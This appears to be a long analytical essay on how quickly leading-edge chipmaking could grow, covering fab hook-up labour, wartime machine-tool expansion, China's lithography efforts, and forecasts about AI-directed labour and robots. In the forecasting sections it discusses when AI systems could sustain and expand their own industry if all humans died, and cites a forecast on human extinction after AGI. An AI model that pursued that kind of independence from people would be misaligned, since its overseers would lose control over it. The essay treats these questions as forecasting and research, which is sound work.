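Hook-up, the job of connecting chipmaking machines to the building, remains largely manual. After movers bring a machine into the cleanroom, crews connect it to power, cooling water, gases, vacuum pumps, exhaust and drains. They test each gas line for leaks and flush out particles before the equipment maker's engineers can start the machine. If a crew of ten took three weeks per machine, connecting Intel's 1,200 machines would take about 700 people a full year.

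A shortage of skilled labour for this work may already have delayed one leading-edge fab. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. Mark Liu, then its chairman, blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip plant, and the company arranged to bring experienced people from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions rejected that explanation and blamed TSMC's management of the project. Production began in late 2024, so the delay was shorter than TSMC had announced.

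If Liu was right, the site lacked particular skills even with about 12,000 workers a day. AI-directed human labour might ease that kind of shortage sooner than robots could. Hook-up would be harder for robots than chamber cleaning in one respect, because a maintenance robot repeats the same job every month, whereas crews connect each machine only once and the pipes run differently from one bay to the next. Equipment makers could help both people and robots by putting the connections in standard positions, which would let builders finish most of the pipework before the machine arrived.

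## Historical cases of building an industry quickly

The evidence on how fast an industry can grow comes from build-ups that people ran, because robots have not yet built one. During the Second World War, American machine tool builders had to expand before arms makers could. Since 2022, China has been trying to make the kinds of chipmaking equipment that export controls keep it from buying.

### Growth before and after a demand shock

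Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden outside shock forced manufacturers of complex goods to raise output quickly. They compared yearly growth before and after each shock. A figure of 2.8 means output multiplied by 2.8 each year. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
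| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

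Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Leading-edge chip output now grows by a factor of about 1.14 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, at which output would double every 9 to 18 months. The fab engineer, assuming advanced AI but no wartime mobilization, forecasts a doubling time of more than four years.

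The choice of cases probably makes fast growth look easier than it is. Output rose in all six, so we can't use them to estimate how often manufacturers fail to respond to a shock. Four of the six also come from a war in which governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Denain and Rivière acknowledge this, but point out that demand for capable robots could be far larger than demand in any of these cases.

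The ratios also depend on how fast output was growing before the shock. US tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year, so a ratio of 1.7 understates how fast tank makers were expanding. The drone figure seems low for an industry that went from small workshops to over two million drones a year, and it may cover a wider group of drones.

The table's main gap for chips is that it includes no production machinery. Tank and aircraft makers could expand only as fast as they could get machine tools, and chipmakers depend on equipment makers in the same way.

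### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber is the only industry in the table that started from almost nothing. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and the government paid for plants to make a substitute. Output grew 4.65-fold a year, a rate that multiplies it by 100 in three years, but much of that growth reflects how little synthetic rubber the country made at first. The four years it took to build the industry, even with government money and wartime urgency, are more informative.

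Building a single photoresist plant and getting customers to approve its product takes three to five years today. The rubber programme built a whole industry in about the same time because the government started many plants at once. However, chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and builders could order pumps, tanks and pipes from existing factories. An automated chip industry might start producing materials with known recipes as quickly, but would probably take longer with those whose recipes still had to be worked out.

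### American machine tools, 1939–1943

The wartime machine tool industry is the closest precedent for expanding the supply of machines that make machines. It was the first US industry to be called a bottleneck, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Most of its builders were small family firms with little capital, and a special machine could take up to two years to build. Time's *Bottlenecks* describes the work as artisan-like.

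| Year | Output | State of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | $145 million | About 20,000 workers |
| 1939 | $200 million | War begins in Europe |
| 1940 | $400–450 million | Most builders resist pressure to expand |
| 1941 | $775–840 million | Builders stop supplying makers of civilian goods |
| 1942 | $1.3–1.5 billion | Output peaks, but orders still exceed supply |
| 1943 | Below 1942 | Supply catches up |

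The 1938 figure comes from *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a wartime article reposted on a history blog. Time's reports gave different figures for 1940 and 1941, so those years are shown as ranges. For 1942, the higher figure of $1.5 billion is a forecast in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, and the lower figure is an estimate from the industry's order backlog.

When aircraft makers began placing large orders in February 1940, most toolmakers at first wanted to ration their customers rather than add capacity, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Like Nittobo with its glass furnaces, they risked owning plants that nobody would need a few years later.

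Once machine tool builders began to expand, they relied heavily on hiring. From 1939 to 1941, their payrolls grew from 43,000 to 110,000 while deliveries rose 4.2-fold, so deliveries per worker rose about 60%. The government also brought in companies from other industries. A General Motors plant built planers, which cut flat surfaces on metal, from an established builder's designs. Makers of printing presses and hoists built other types of machine tools.

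Toolmakers could not supply everyone, so the government decided who got machine tools first. In early 1941 its production agency told toolmakers to stop supplying makers of civilian goods from 2 March, Time reported. By 1942 a series of "E" orders controlled who received machine tools, according to the War Production Board's *Priorities, Orders in Force* (1942). Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out a priority system for the tools. He found that officials wanted new arms plants but generally did not realize the buildings would be useless without machine tools.

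Planners running a priority system also have to decide how many tools the toolmakers keep. Suppose the lathes in a tool plant can double in number every six months, and the war will last two more years. A lathe that goes straight to an arms maker does two years of arms work. If it stays in the tool plant for the first year, there are four lathes by the end of that year, and together they do four years of arms work in the second. But if the war will last only six more months, keeping the lathe in the tool plant produces no arms. An automated chip industry would face the same choice, and could make more chips in the long run by using its first machine tools to make more tools. Wartime planners needed weapons soon, so an industry that can wait longer for its output might expand its toolmaking faster than they did.

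When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, toolmakers were delivering $100 million of tools a month. The War Production Board asked for $166 million a month in 1942. In December 1942 it announced that unfilled orders had passed $1 billion and would take nine months to fill, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942). That implies output of roughly $110 to $130 million a month, well below the board's request. The board also said output was fifteen times that of 1939, but the dollar figures imply about seven times.

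Output peaked in 1942, according to American Machinist. At the December rate, builders would have filled their existing orders by about September 1943, so the shortage probably ended that year, more than three years after the first large orders.

From 1939 to 1942, toolmakers' output in dollars doubled about every 12 to 13 months. It grew about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold from 1938 to 1939, so the ratio of the two growth factors was about 1.4. That is at the bottom of Denain and Rivière's range, though a single year is a weak baseline. ASML's output of EUV machines grew by 5% in 2025, and the expansion it is considering would raise growth to 36% a year, a ratio of 1.3. ASML may therefore be planning for an acceleration close to that of the wartime toolmakers, but from a much lower initial growth rate.

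Weapons took longer still. In *Tooling up for 44-54?*, Time reported that to make most of the weapons then in use, manufacturers had ordered tools in late 1940, opened plants in 1941 and produced the weapons six months before the article appeared. It expected weapons made with 1942 tools to reach the fighting in late 1943 or 1944. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* dates the peak of US arms production to late 1943 and early 1944, about a year after the peak in machine tools.

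### Idle machines and idle workers

The wartime machine tool industry had a great deal of unused capacity. In spring 1941, about 75% of its machines ran one shift, five days a week, and 20% ran two, according to government studies cited in *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941). If the other 5% ran three shifts, moving every machine to three would have raised machine hours 2.3-fold. Output in 1942 was at most 1.9 times that of 1941, so extra shifts could in principle account for all of that growth.

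There were also people to work those shifts, since five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941 (*Industrial Mobilization*). Aircraft makers could use the car industry's plants and methods, and the government paid almost 90% of the cost of expansion and conversion. With that help, aircraft makers had nearly all the capacity they needed within a year of the US entering the war (*The Army Air Forces in World War II*).

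Leading-edge chipmaking has less slack than wartime industry had. Fabs already run day and night, and no other industry has plants that could easily switch to polishing EUV mirrors. If people run the expansion in the usual way, production of chipmaking equipment would therefore probably take longer to double than the roughly one year it took in wartime industry. Robots could add some slack by working nights at suppliers that still close in the evening.

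### The same industry in the Korean War

American toolmakers raised output more than tenfold from the prewar average within three years during the Second World War, but they could not repeat this in the Korean War. When the Korean War began in June 1950, a Senate committee expected them to multiply output again, but almost two years later arms makers were still short of tools. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) describes a company that ordered a lathe in September 1950 for delivery the following May. The builder postponed delivery five times, most recently to June 1952.

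The industry had suffered a severe slump after 1945, and in 1952 it employed no more than 75,000 people, compared with 110,000 in 1941. Its spokesmen blamed the government for providing too little help for more than a year after the war began. Others accused the builders of being reluctant to expand or subcontract.

The rules for allocating machine tools caused some of the delay. A small manufacturer needed a defence contract to get a machine tool, but often needed the tool to bid for the contract. Meanwhile, schools had unused lathes and grinders left over from the previous war. The owner of one Florida machine shop found a lathe still in its crate at the local high school, but the school would not sell or lease it.

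AI could help with this kind of problem by finding idle machines and matching them to urgent jobs, if the owners were allowed to part with them. The slump is harder to avoid, because a machine supplier that expands tenfold to equip new fabs will lose most of its orders when those fabs stop expanding.

### China's chipmaking equipment

China's attempt to replace foreign chipmaking equipment tests how long it takes to duplicate an existing supply chain. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and in 2022 it introduced broad export controls on advanced chipmaking technology. China could still buy many other machines, and its spending on fab equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024.

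Chinese equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The table compares these domestic shares with CSET's figures for Chinese companies' share of the world market.

| Equipment | Domestic share in China, 2025 | Share of world sales, 2019 | Share of world sales, 2024 |
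|---|---|---|---|
| Etch (world figures include cleaning) | Over 40% | Under 3% | Almost 9% |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 2% | 7% |
| Measurement | 25% | Not given | Not given |
| Lithography | 18% | Negligible gain over the period | Negligible gain over the period |

Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the overall share lower, at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and forecasts 39% in 2030. The two estimates probably use different definitions of domestic equipment, but in both the share roughly triples in three or four years.

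Individual companies have grown quickly. Naura, China's largest equipment maker, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. If the fourth quarter matched the average of the other three, its revenue grew by 43% a year and doubled about every two years. Naura gained some of that revenue by taking customers from foreign companies, so the world's supply of equipment grew more slowly.

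Sales figures don't show how advanced the machines are. CSET found that Chinese companies had less than 1% of the 2024 market for atomic layer deposition machines, which lay down films one layer of atoms at a time for the most advanced chips. Most Chinese-made lithography machines were for older chips or for packaging.

Policy has also created demand for Chinese equipment. Beijing reportedly won't approve a fab expansion unless at least half of the new equipment is Chinese (van Gerven, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, 2026). This demand matters because equipment makers improve their machines by working with the fabs that use them. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback from fabs as the critical barrier at advanced processes.

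### China's lithography machines

China has progressed much more slowly in lithography. The state-owned company Aishengna has begun making immersion machines and reportedly plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML ships about 130 a year. Delays at Japanese parts suppliers have limited the 2026 total, Tom's Hardware reports. The first machines will go to chipmakers for testing, and nobody has published how many wafers an hour they can process. Chinese chipmakers make their existing 7-nanometer chips with machines they bought from ASML before the export controls, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*.

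China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Much of the knowledge and many of the parts came from abroad. Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and Reuters' sources said it would have been almost impossible without them. The government had offered returning specialists signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The team took components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand, and used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras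 record each desk, and they earn a bonus for every successful reassembly. But the project has struggled to match Zeiss's mirrors.

Another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in October 2026 and claims that 90% of its parts are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. According to Tom's Hardware, the sources in ASML's production machines produce roughly 600 watts, 40 times as much, and a Chinese university group's source produces about 100 watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years.

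The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reaches a similar estimate from ASML's own history. It treats the Shenzhen prototype as comparable to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometer chips with ASML's EUV machines 12 to 14 years later, in 2020. Adding the same interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for large-scale production in China. A second method, which counts from the start of each country's development effort, gives 2038 to 2044. For immersion machines good enough to make 7-nanometer chips in volume, the two methods give 2032 to 2038.

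These forecasts rest on one company's history and assume that copying a machine takes as long as inventing it. China can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as trying xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and TRUMPF, which were already leaders in optics and lasers, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. The AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence.

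Until export controls tightened, Chinese fabs had little reason to test domestic lithography machines, because ASML's were better and they could still buy many of them. Lack of money has been a lesser obstacle. A Chinese national fund is directing $47.5 billion toward lithography and chip design software, and more than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the EUV programme.

### Buying machines instead of copying them

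An AI-run industry would be in a much better position than China if it could buy from ASML and its suppliers. It could start with working EUV machines and pay Zeiss to expand, much as the US government paid for aircraft plants. Zeiss's staff could also teach robots to make the machines' mirrors. This would resemble the wartime expansion of machine tool production more than China's effort, though there would be less idle capacity to use. China's experience would be a better guide if governments blocked the sales or the suppliers refused to share their methods.

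The historical cases also provide little evidence of how much time AI could save. The wartime toolmakers had no AI, and for most of the period since 2022 China had none that could take over the engineering. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help write the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine and replace some physical experiments with simulations. If half of the 12 to 14 years between ASML's demonstration machines and large-scale production was design and analysis, AI that did this work instantly would cut the total to six or seven years.

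The rest of that time would go to building and testing hardware. Reuters reports that each of Zeiss's mirrors takes months to make. If every design change needed a new set of mirrors, and each set took six months, a developer could try only 12 designs in succession in six years. It could try more by building several at once, but each would need its own mirrors.

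## Forecasts: how long growth stays tied to human-operated capacity

The fab engineer whose forecast appeared earlier, who develops AI for a Samsung plant in the United States, expects advanced AI to raise the growth of leading-edge chip output from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%. Ajeya Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to run and expand its own industry without people. Both could be right, because the engineer's forecast covers two to three years and output could grow much faster after that.

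### A small gain over two or three years

An engineer expects AI to multiply the yearly growth rate for chips of all kinds by 1.2 to 1.3, raising it from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%, but calls the multiplier "ultimately a guess". The forecast stays the same even if capable humanoid robots arrive immediately, which the engineer considers highly unlikely.

The AI in this forecast does only office work, but the engineer thinks other things slow expansion. ASML's suppliers need time to add capacity, concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow faults appear. Leading-edge fabs have also needed one to two years to raise the yield of a new process, which allows only four to nine consecutive 12-week passes through the process. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace these passes, because a change in step 50 may cause a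 defect in step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day.

Humanoids add little in this forecast because they mainly replace technicians. Even perfectly reliable ones might raise a fab's output by less than 1%. Chipmakers would also test them for months before using them, since a robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses. The engineer also thinks people could fill technician jobs fast enough. Short courses take 8 to 10 weeks, and a full qualification takes two years.

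This is convincing about maintenance, where eliminating all downtime would add less than 4% to output, but less so about robots that build fabs or work nights at parts suppliers. The 14% baseline may also be too low now. ASML's planned shipments would increase the number of EUV machines in use by 22 to 24% a year. Raising that growth rate by the engineer's 20 to 30% gives 26 to 31% a year, which would double the number of machines in a little under three years. Chip output would grow more slowly if newer chips need more EUV steps.

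The short horizon matters because most fabs that will open in the next three years are already under construction, so robots could add few new ones in that time. A chipmaker that grows 18.2% a year instead of 14% would also have only 11% more output after three years.

Binder expects an automated economy to eventually double about every year, but thinks electricity output would take about four years to double the first time. That averages 19% growth a year, almost the same as the engineer's upper figure of 18.2% for chip output. Binder expects electricity output to double again in the following two years, while chip output growing at 18.2% would rise by 40%.

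### Dates for an industry without people

In January, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. On that forecast, if everyone died in early 2036, the AI systems left behind would probably keep growing. Cotra argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry would start using the necessary capabilities within a couple of years of their arrival. The industry adopts new technology quickly and faces few consumer regulations, and AI companies could try to take over the work of suppliers that automate too slowly. Two years may be enough to install AI software throughout the chain but, judging by the parts counts, is too short to build robots for every mine and parts supplier.

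A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines three thresholds for any industry. Adequacy means machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Parity means losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. Supremacy means output would rise if the people left, much as a chess computer gains nothing from a human partner. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people.

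Cotra's median date for parity in AI production, including fabs, their equipment and power plants, is mid-2032, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 forecast from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood's own median is late 2034 for a harder milestone that requires fully autonomous manufacturing and also covers winning wars.

Parity implies adequacy, because if losing the people stopped all output, losing the AI could not be worse. A median forecast of mid-2032 for parity therefore seems early compared with Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency may be the stricter standard, though, since it requires AI systems to keep growing indefinitely and to find new materials and energy as old sources run out.

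The gap between the median dates for finishing two stages is a poor guide to how long the second stage would take. If two independent stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each is one year. But there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for finishing both is 11 years, ten years after the median for finishing the first. Redwood Research's medians for two stages of cognitive automation are 3.5 years apart, yet it expects the typical gap between them to be about 1.75 years.

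Cotra and Lee define self-sufficiency the same way, so their forecasts do conflict. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of reaching it within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens, with a median forecast of about 50 years. Lee's main reason is that earlier robots spread slowly. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years ago, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

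Waymo is a good comparison for fab maintenance, where rare errors are expensive. Starship is a weaker one because its business, according to Lee, was not very profitable, whereas chipmakers have more demand than they can meet. Cotra's forecast also includes routes that Lee considers much less likely, such as superintelligent AI designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. An AI population that grew that way might not need automated fabs.

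The AI Futures Project's latest dates are much earlier, but they are for cognitive milestones that don't require robots. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

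The group's scenarios do include the physical economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario had most of the economy automated by about 2029 and AI able to survive without people as early as 2030. The post's answer to whether the forecasters really expected that speed is "Sort of no". The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth in this slower world as "roughly doubling every year", which presumably means that the economy doubles, not its growth rate.

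The related questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are not about self-sufficiency. On *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Self-sufficient AI could exist without killing anyone, so the chance of self-sufficiency could be far higher. Metaculus's criteria for general AI, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, include a two-hour Turing test and general robotic capabilities. An AI could meet these criteria long before robots staffed a fab.

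| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| The fab engineer | AI does all digital office work, and people keep expanding the fabs | Leading-edge output grows 16.8–18.2% a year for two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra, as given by Redwood Research | AI production would suffer more from losing AI than from losing people | Median mid-2032 |
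| Redwood Research | The same, for AI production and war combined | Median late 2034 |
| Cotra | AI could keep growing if everyone died | Over 50% by early 2036 |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | AI could keep growing if everyone died | Under 10% by 2046, median about 2076 |

Even the earliest of these dates for cognitive work would leave years in which people did most of the physical work.

### Why people would come before robots

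If AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and demand for robots surges, Denain and Rivière's plausible case would add 4.5 to 7.5 million robots by the end of 2030. If each did the work of one to four people, they could replace 0.2 to 1.5% of the roughly two billion people who do physical work.

Those two billion people are available now, and an AI can direct a worker through a phone camera and an earpiece. *The industrial explosion* therefore predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before autonomous robot factories. AI would watch each worker and give specific advice, improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large projects such as building a fab. Robots would gradually take over, leaving people the jobs where they had the greatest advantage.

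The speed of this stage depends partly on whether people accept it. Lee hopes workers would refuse to live under constant instruction from an AI that ran everything. The chip industry might avoid such refusals by paying well. A fab's payroll is about 5% of its sales, so doubling wages would cost another 5% of sales. A small valve maker with thin profits could not outbid other employers so easily.

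### A tenfold gain, applied to chips

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The industrial explosion* that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots were needed. They multiply three factors:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down to about 10

The first factor of 2 comes from more productive workers, since studies within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The factor of 3 comes from better-run organisations, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The last factor of 2 comes from office workers moving into manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note and are uncertain about all three factors.

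These factors apply better to an economy with many average firms and idle machines than to chipmaking. The last two columns below are rough judgments of how much each factor could raise output from a company's existing machines.

| Factor | Whole economy | Existing leading-edge fab | Makers of equipment and precision parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | About 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 3 |
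| More manual workers | 2 | About 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Combined | About 10 | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 12 |

Machines in a fab process wafers day and night, so faster or additional technicians add little output. Better management could help a fab with poor yield. Raising yield from 50% to 80% would produce 1.6 times as many working chips from the same wafers, but a fab whose yield is already high would gain much less.

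The range for suppliers is wide because they differ so much. A machine shop that closes at night could run extra shifts, and AI could teach it the methods of better shops. But Zeiss has no better-run competitor in EUV mirrors to copy, and extra polishers would not raise its output if its measuring machines are already fully used. Some of the threefold gap between firms probably comes from better machines, which AI advice alone cannot supply.

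Hiring can greatly increase output where machines stand idle, as it did for the wartime toolmakers. AI-directed labour might bring similar gains in machining parts and connecting machines in new fabs.

A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, enough for a little over three years of growth in an economy that doubles every year. A 1.6-fold gain covers about two-thirds of one doubling. Leading-edge chipmakers would therefore need new fabs and EUV machines much sooner than most industries would need new plants. People could still build these fabs and machines, and AI would help most if it let suppliers train new specialists quickly.

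### When people must still do one task in 20

Robots could eventually do most of this work while people kept a small share. Binder argues that freed workers could take up the one task in 20 that remains, and the same reasoning applies to any share. If people must do a fraction f of the work behind each unit of output, the same workforce can support 1/f times as much output.

| Work that people must do | Possible growth before more workers are needed | Time at one doubling a year |
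|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 year |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 years |
| 5%, or one task in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 years |

Once everyone was doing the remaining tasks, engineers would have to halve the human share every year for output to keep doubling.

Freed workers can't take up specialist tasks such as EUV mirror polishing until someone trains them. If one polisher in five trains a newcomer each year, the number of polishers grows by 20% annually. If every polisher trained one, the number would double each year, although they would polish less while teaching. AI could speed this up by instructing each newcomer individually, provided it had the specialists' knowledge.

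Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion but not stop it. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and Binder calls a few more years "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. This is reasonable when asking whether fast growth will ever happen, but less helpful for planning chip supply, where a delay of three or four years covers most of the period that matters.

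### Jobs scattered across many places

Lee objects to the idea of a small human workforce because the remaining tasks would be scattered. Lee's examples are work at the mine in Chile, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them.

ASML has 5,100 suppliers. If each had one site that needed three specialists of different kinds on hand at all hours, 15,300 people would be on duty at any moment. Covering 168 hours a week with 40-hour jobs takes 4.2 people per position, or about 64,000 people in total. That is far more than the thousand workers Cotra imagined, and it leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers, the mines and the power plants. Reaching ten million people would take about 800,000 such sites.

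Remote control could reduce the number, and it was enough for every task in Chen and colleagues' robot test. If sites needed each kind of specialist only 5% of the time and one pool of operators served every site, the 64,000 would fall to about 3,200, plus spare staff for busy periods. The robots would need bodies capable of the work, and a broken robot might still need someone nearby to repair it.

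Lee's objection is stronger against self-sufficiency than against fast growth. An industry that needed 64,000 people in the right places would fail without them, but it could easily hire that many and keep growing. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Even if that number fell a thousandfold, the industry would still depend on tens of thousands of people to survive.

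### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee's thought experiment, in which the chip industry's workers vanish and leave only machines and textbooks, is also mainly about self-sufficiency. In a real build-up, the workers would still be there, and companies would have to spread their know-how to new sites. Much of that know-how would probably move with experienced people, as it has at TSMC's Arizona site and in China's EUV project.

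Cotra's first reply, that companies will train AI on whatever work is profitable to automate, seems weaker for parts makers far up the supply chain. When Clara Collier raised this in the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that general-purpose robotics would handle their work too. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training, so companies did not automate them one by one. Physical work might go the same way, and a robot that has learned thousands of tasks might need little extra training to work in a valve factory.

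Recent robot tests give this some support, since general-purpose language models have overtaken models built for robots. But the language models learned from enormous amounts of text, and nobody has a comparable record of physical skill. AI-directed human labour could help create one, because the cameras that let AI guide workers would also record how experts do their jobs. The Shenzhen EUV laboratory already films its recent graduates in much the same way. Video would capture the order of the steps and many small tricks, but not how hard a technician presses on a seal.

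Cotra's other reply is learning by trial and error. This could work quickly for a job that takes an hour and shows its result at once, such as connecting a pipe and testing it for leaks. It would be slow for finding the right settings when their effects appear only in finished chips. Companies could avoid many of those trials by recording what their experts know before they retire or leave.

### Signs to watch

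Some of these disagreements should narrow within a few years. The fab engineer has said the forecast would change if, for example, AI helped ASML increase production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. It would also change if AI could predict yield without test wafers, if concrete reached full strength within hours, or if there were a new way to print fine patterns without EUV.

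| Observation | As of December 2026 | Evidence for faster growth | Evidence for slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines shipped in a year | About 65 expected in 2026, 110 under study for 2028 | Over 200 within two years | 110 or fewer in 2028, despite guaranteed orders |
| Time to build a fab | 3–5 years | Under 2 years at several sites | No change after robots join the crews |
| Time to raise yield on a new process | 1–2 years | A few months | No change despite better AI |
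| Robots cleaning etching chambers | On sale, with no published failure rate | Months of unaided work in several fabs | Technicians still finish or repeat many jobs |
| AI-guided training of mirror polishers | No public results | Expert quality within months | Still years |
| People needed to sustain AI systems | Cotra guesses tens of millions | A count that halves every year or two | A count that stays level as robots spread |

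Either demand or supply can limit EUV output. If ASML ships 110 machines in 2028 because nobody paid for more, that would be weak evidence of how fast it could expand. The engineer's case would be much stronger if customers had guaranteed orders for 200 and Zeiss could not make the mirrors.

A surge in demand for robots should show up first in the output of established types. The output of robotic arms has been doubling every eight years, but Denain and Rivière estimate that a demand shock could cut the doubling time for mature types to roughly 10 to 16 months. Humanoid output is harder to interpret while few humanoids do industrial work. The number of hours of industrial work they do between repairs would be more informative.

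Cotra and Lee would read the spread of specialised robots differently. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people would remain essential. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would change Lee's mind, even if the robots were not very good. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work, humanoid or not. Cotra would also expect robot-based self-sufficiency to come later if general-purpose robotics stopped improving for the next couple of years, but test results since September make such a stall less likely.

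Cotra would most like to see a map of the AI supply chain that shows what people and machines do at each step, from the mines to TSMC's fabs, and how many people could leave without stopping it. Repeating the count each year would show how fast the chain's dependence on people was falling. A chipmaker could begin with its own fabs and ask its equipment suppliers for the same figures. The smaller suppliers further up the chain, where Lee expects many of the remaining people to be, would be harder to survey.
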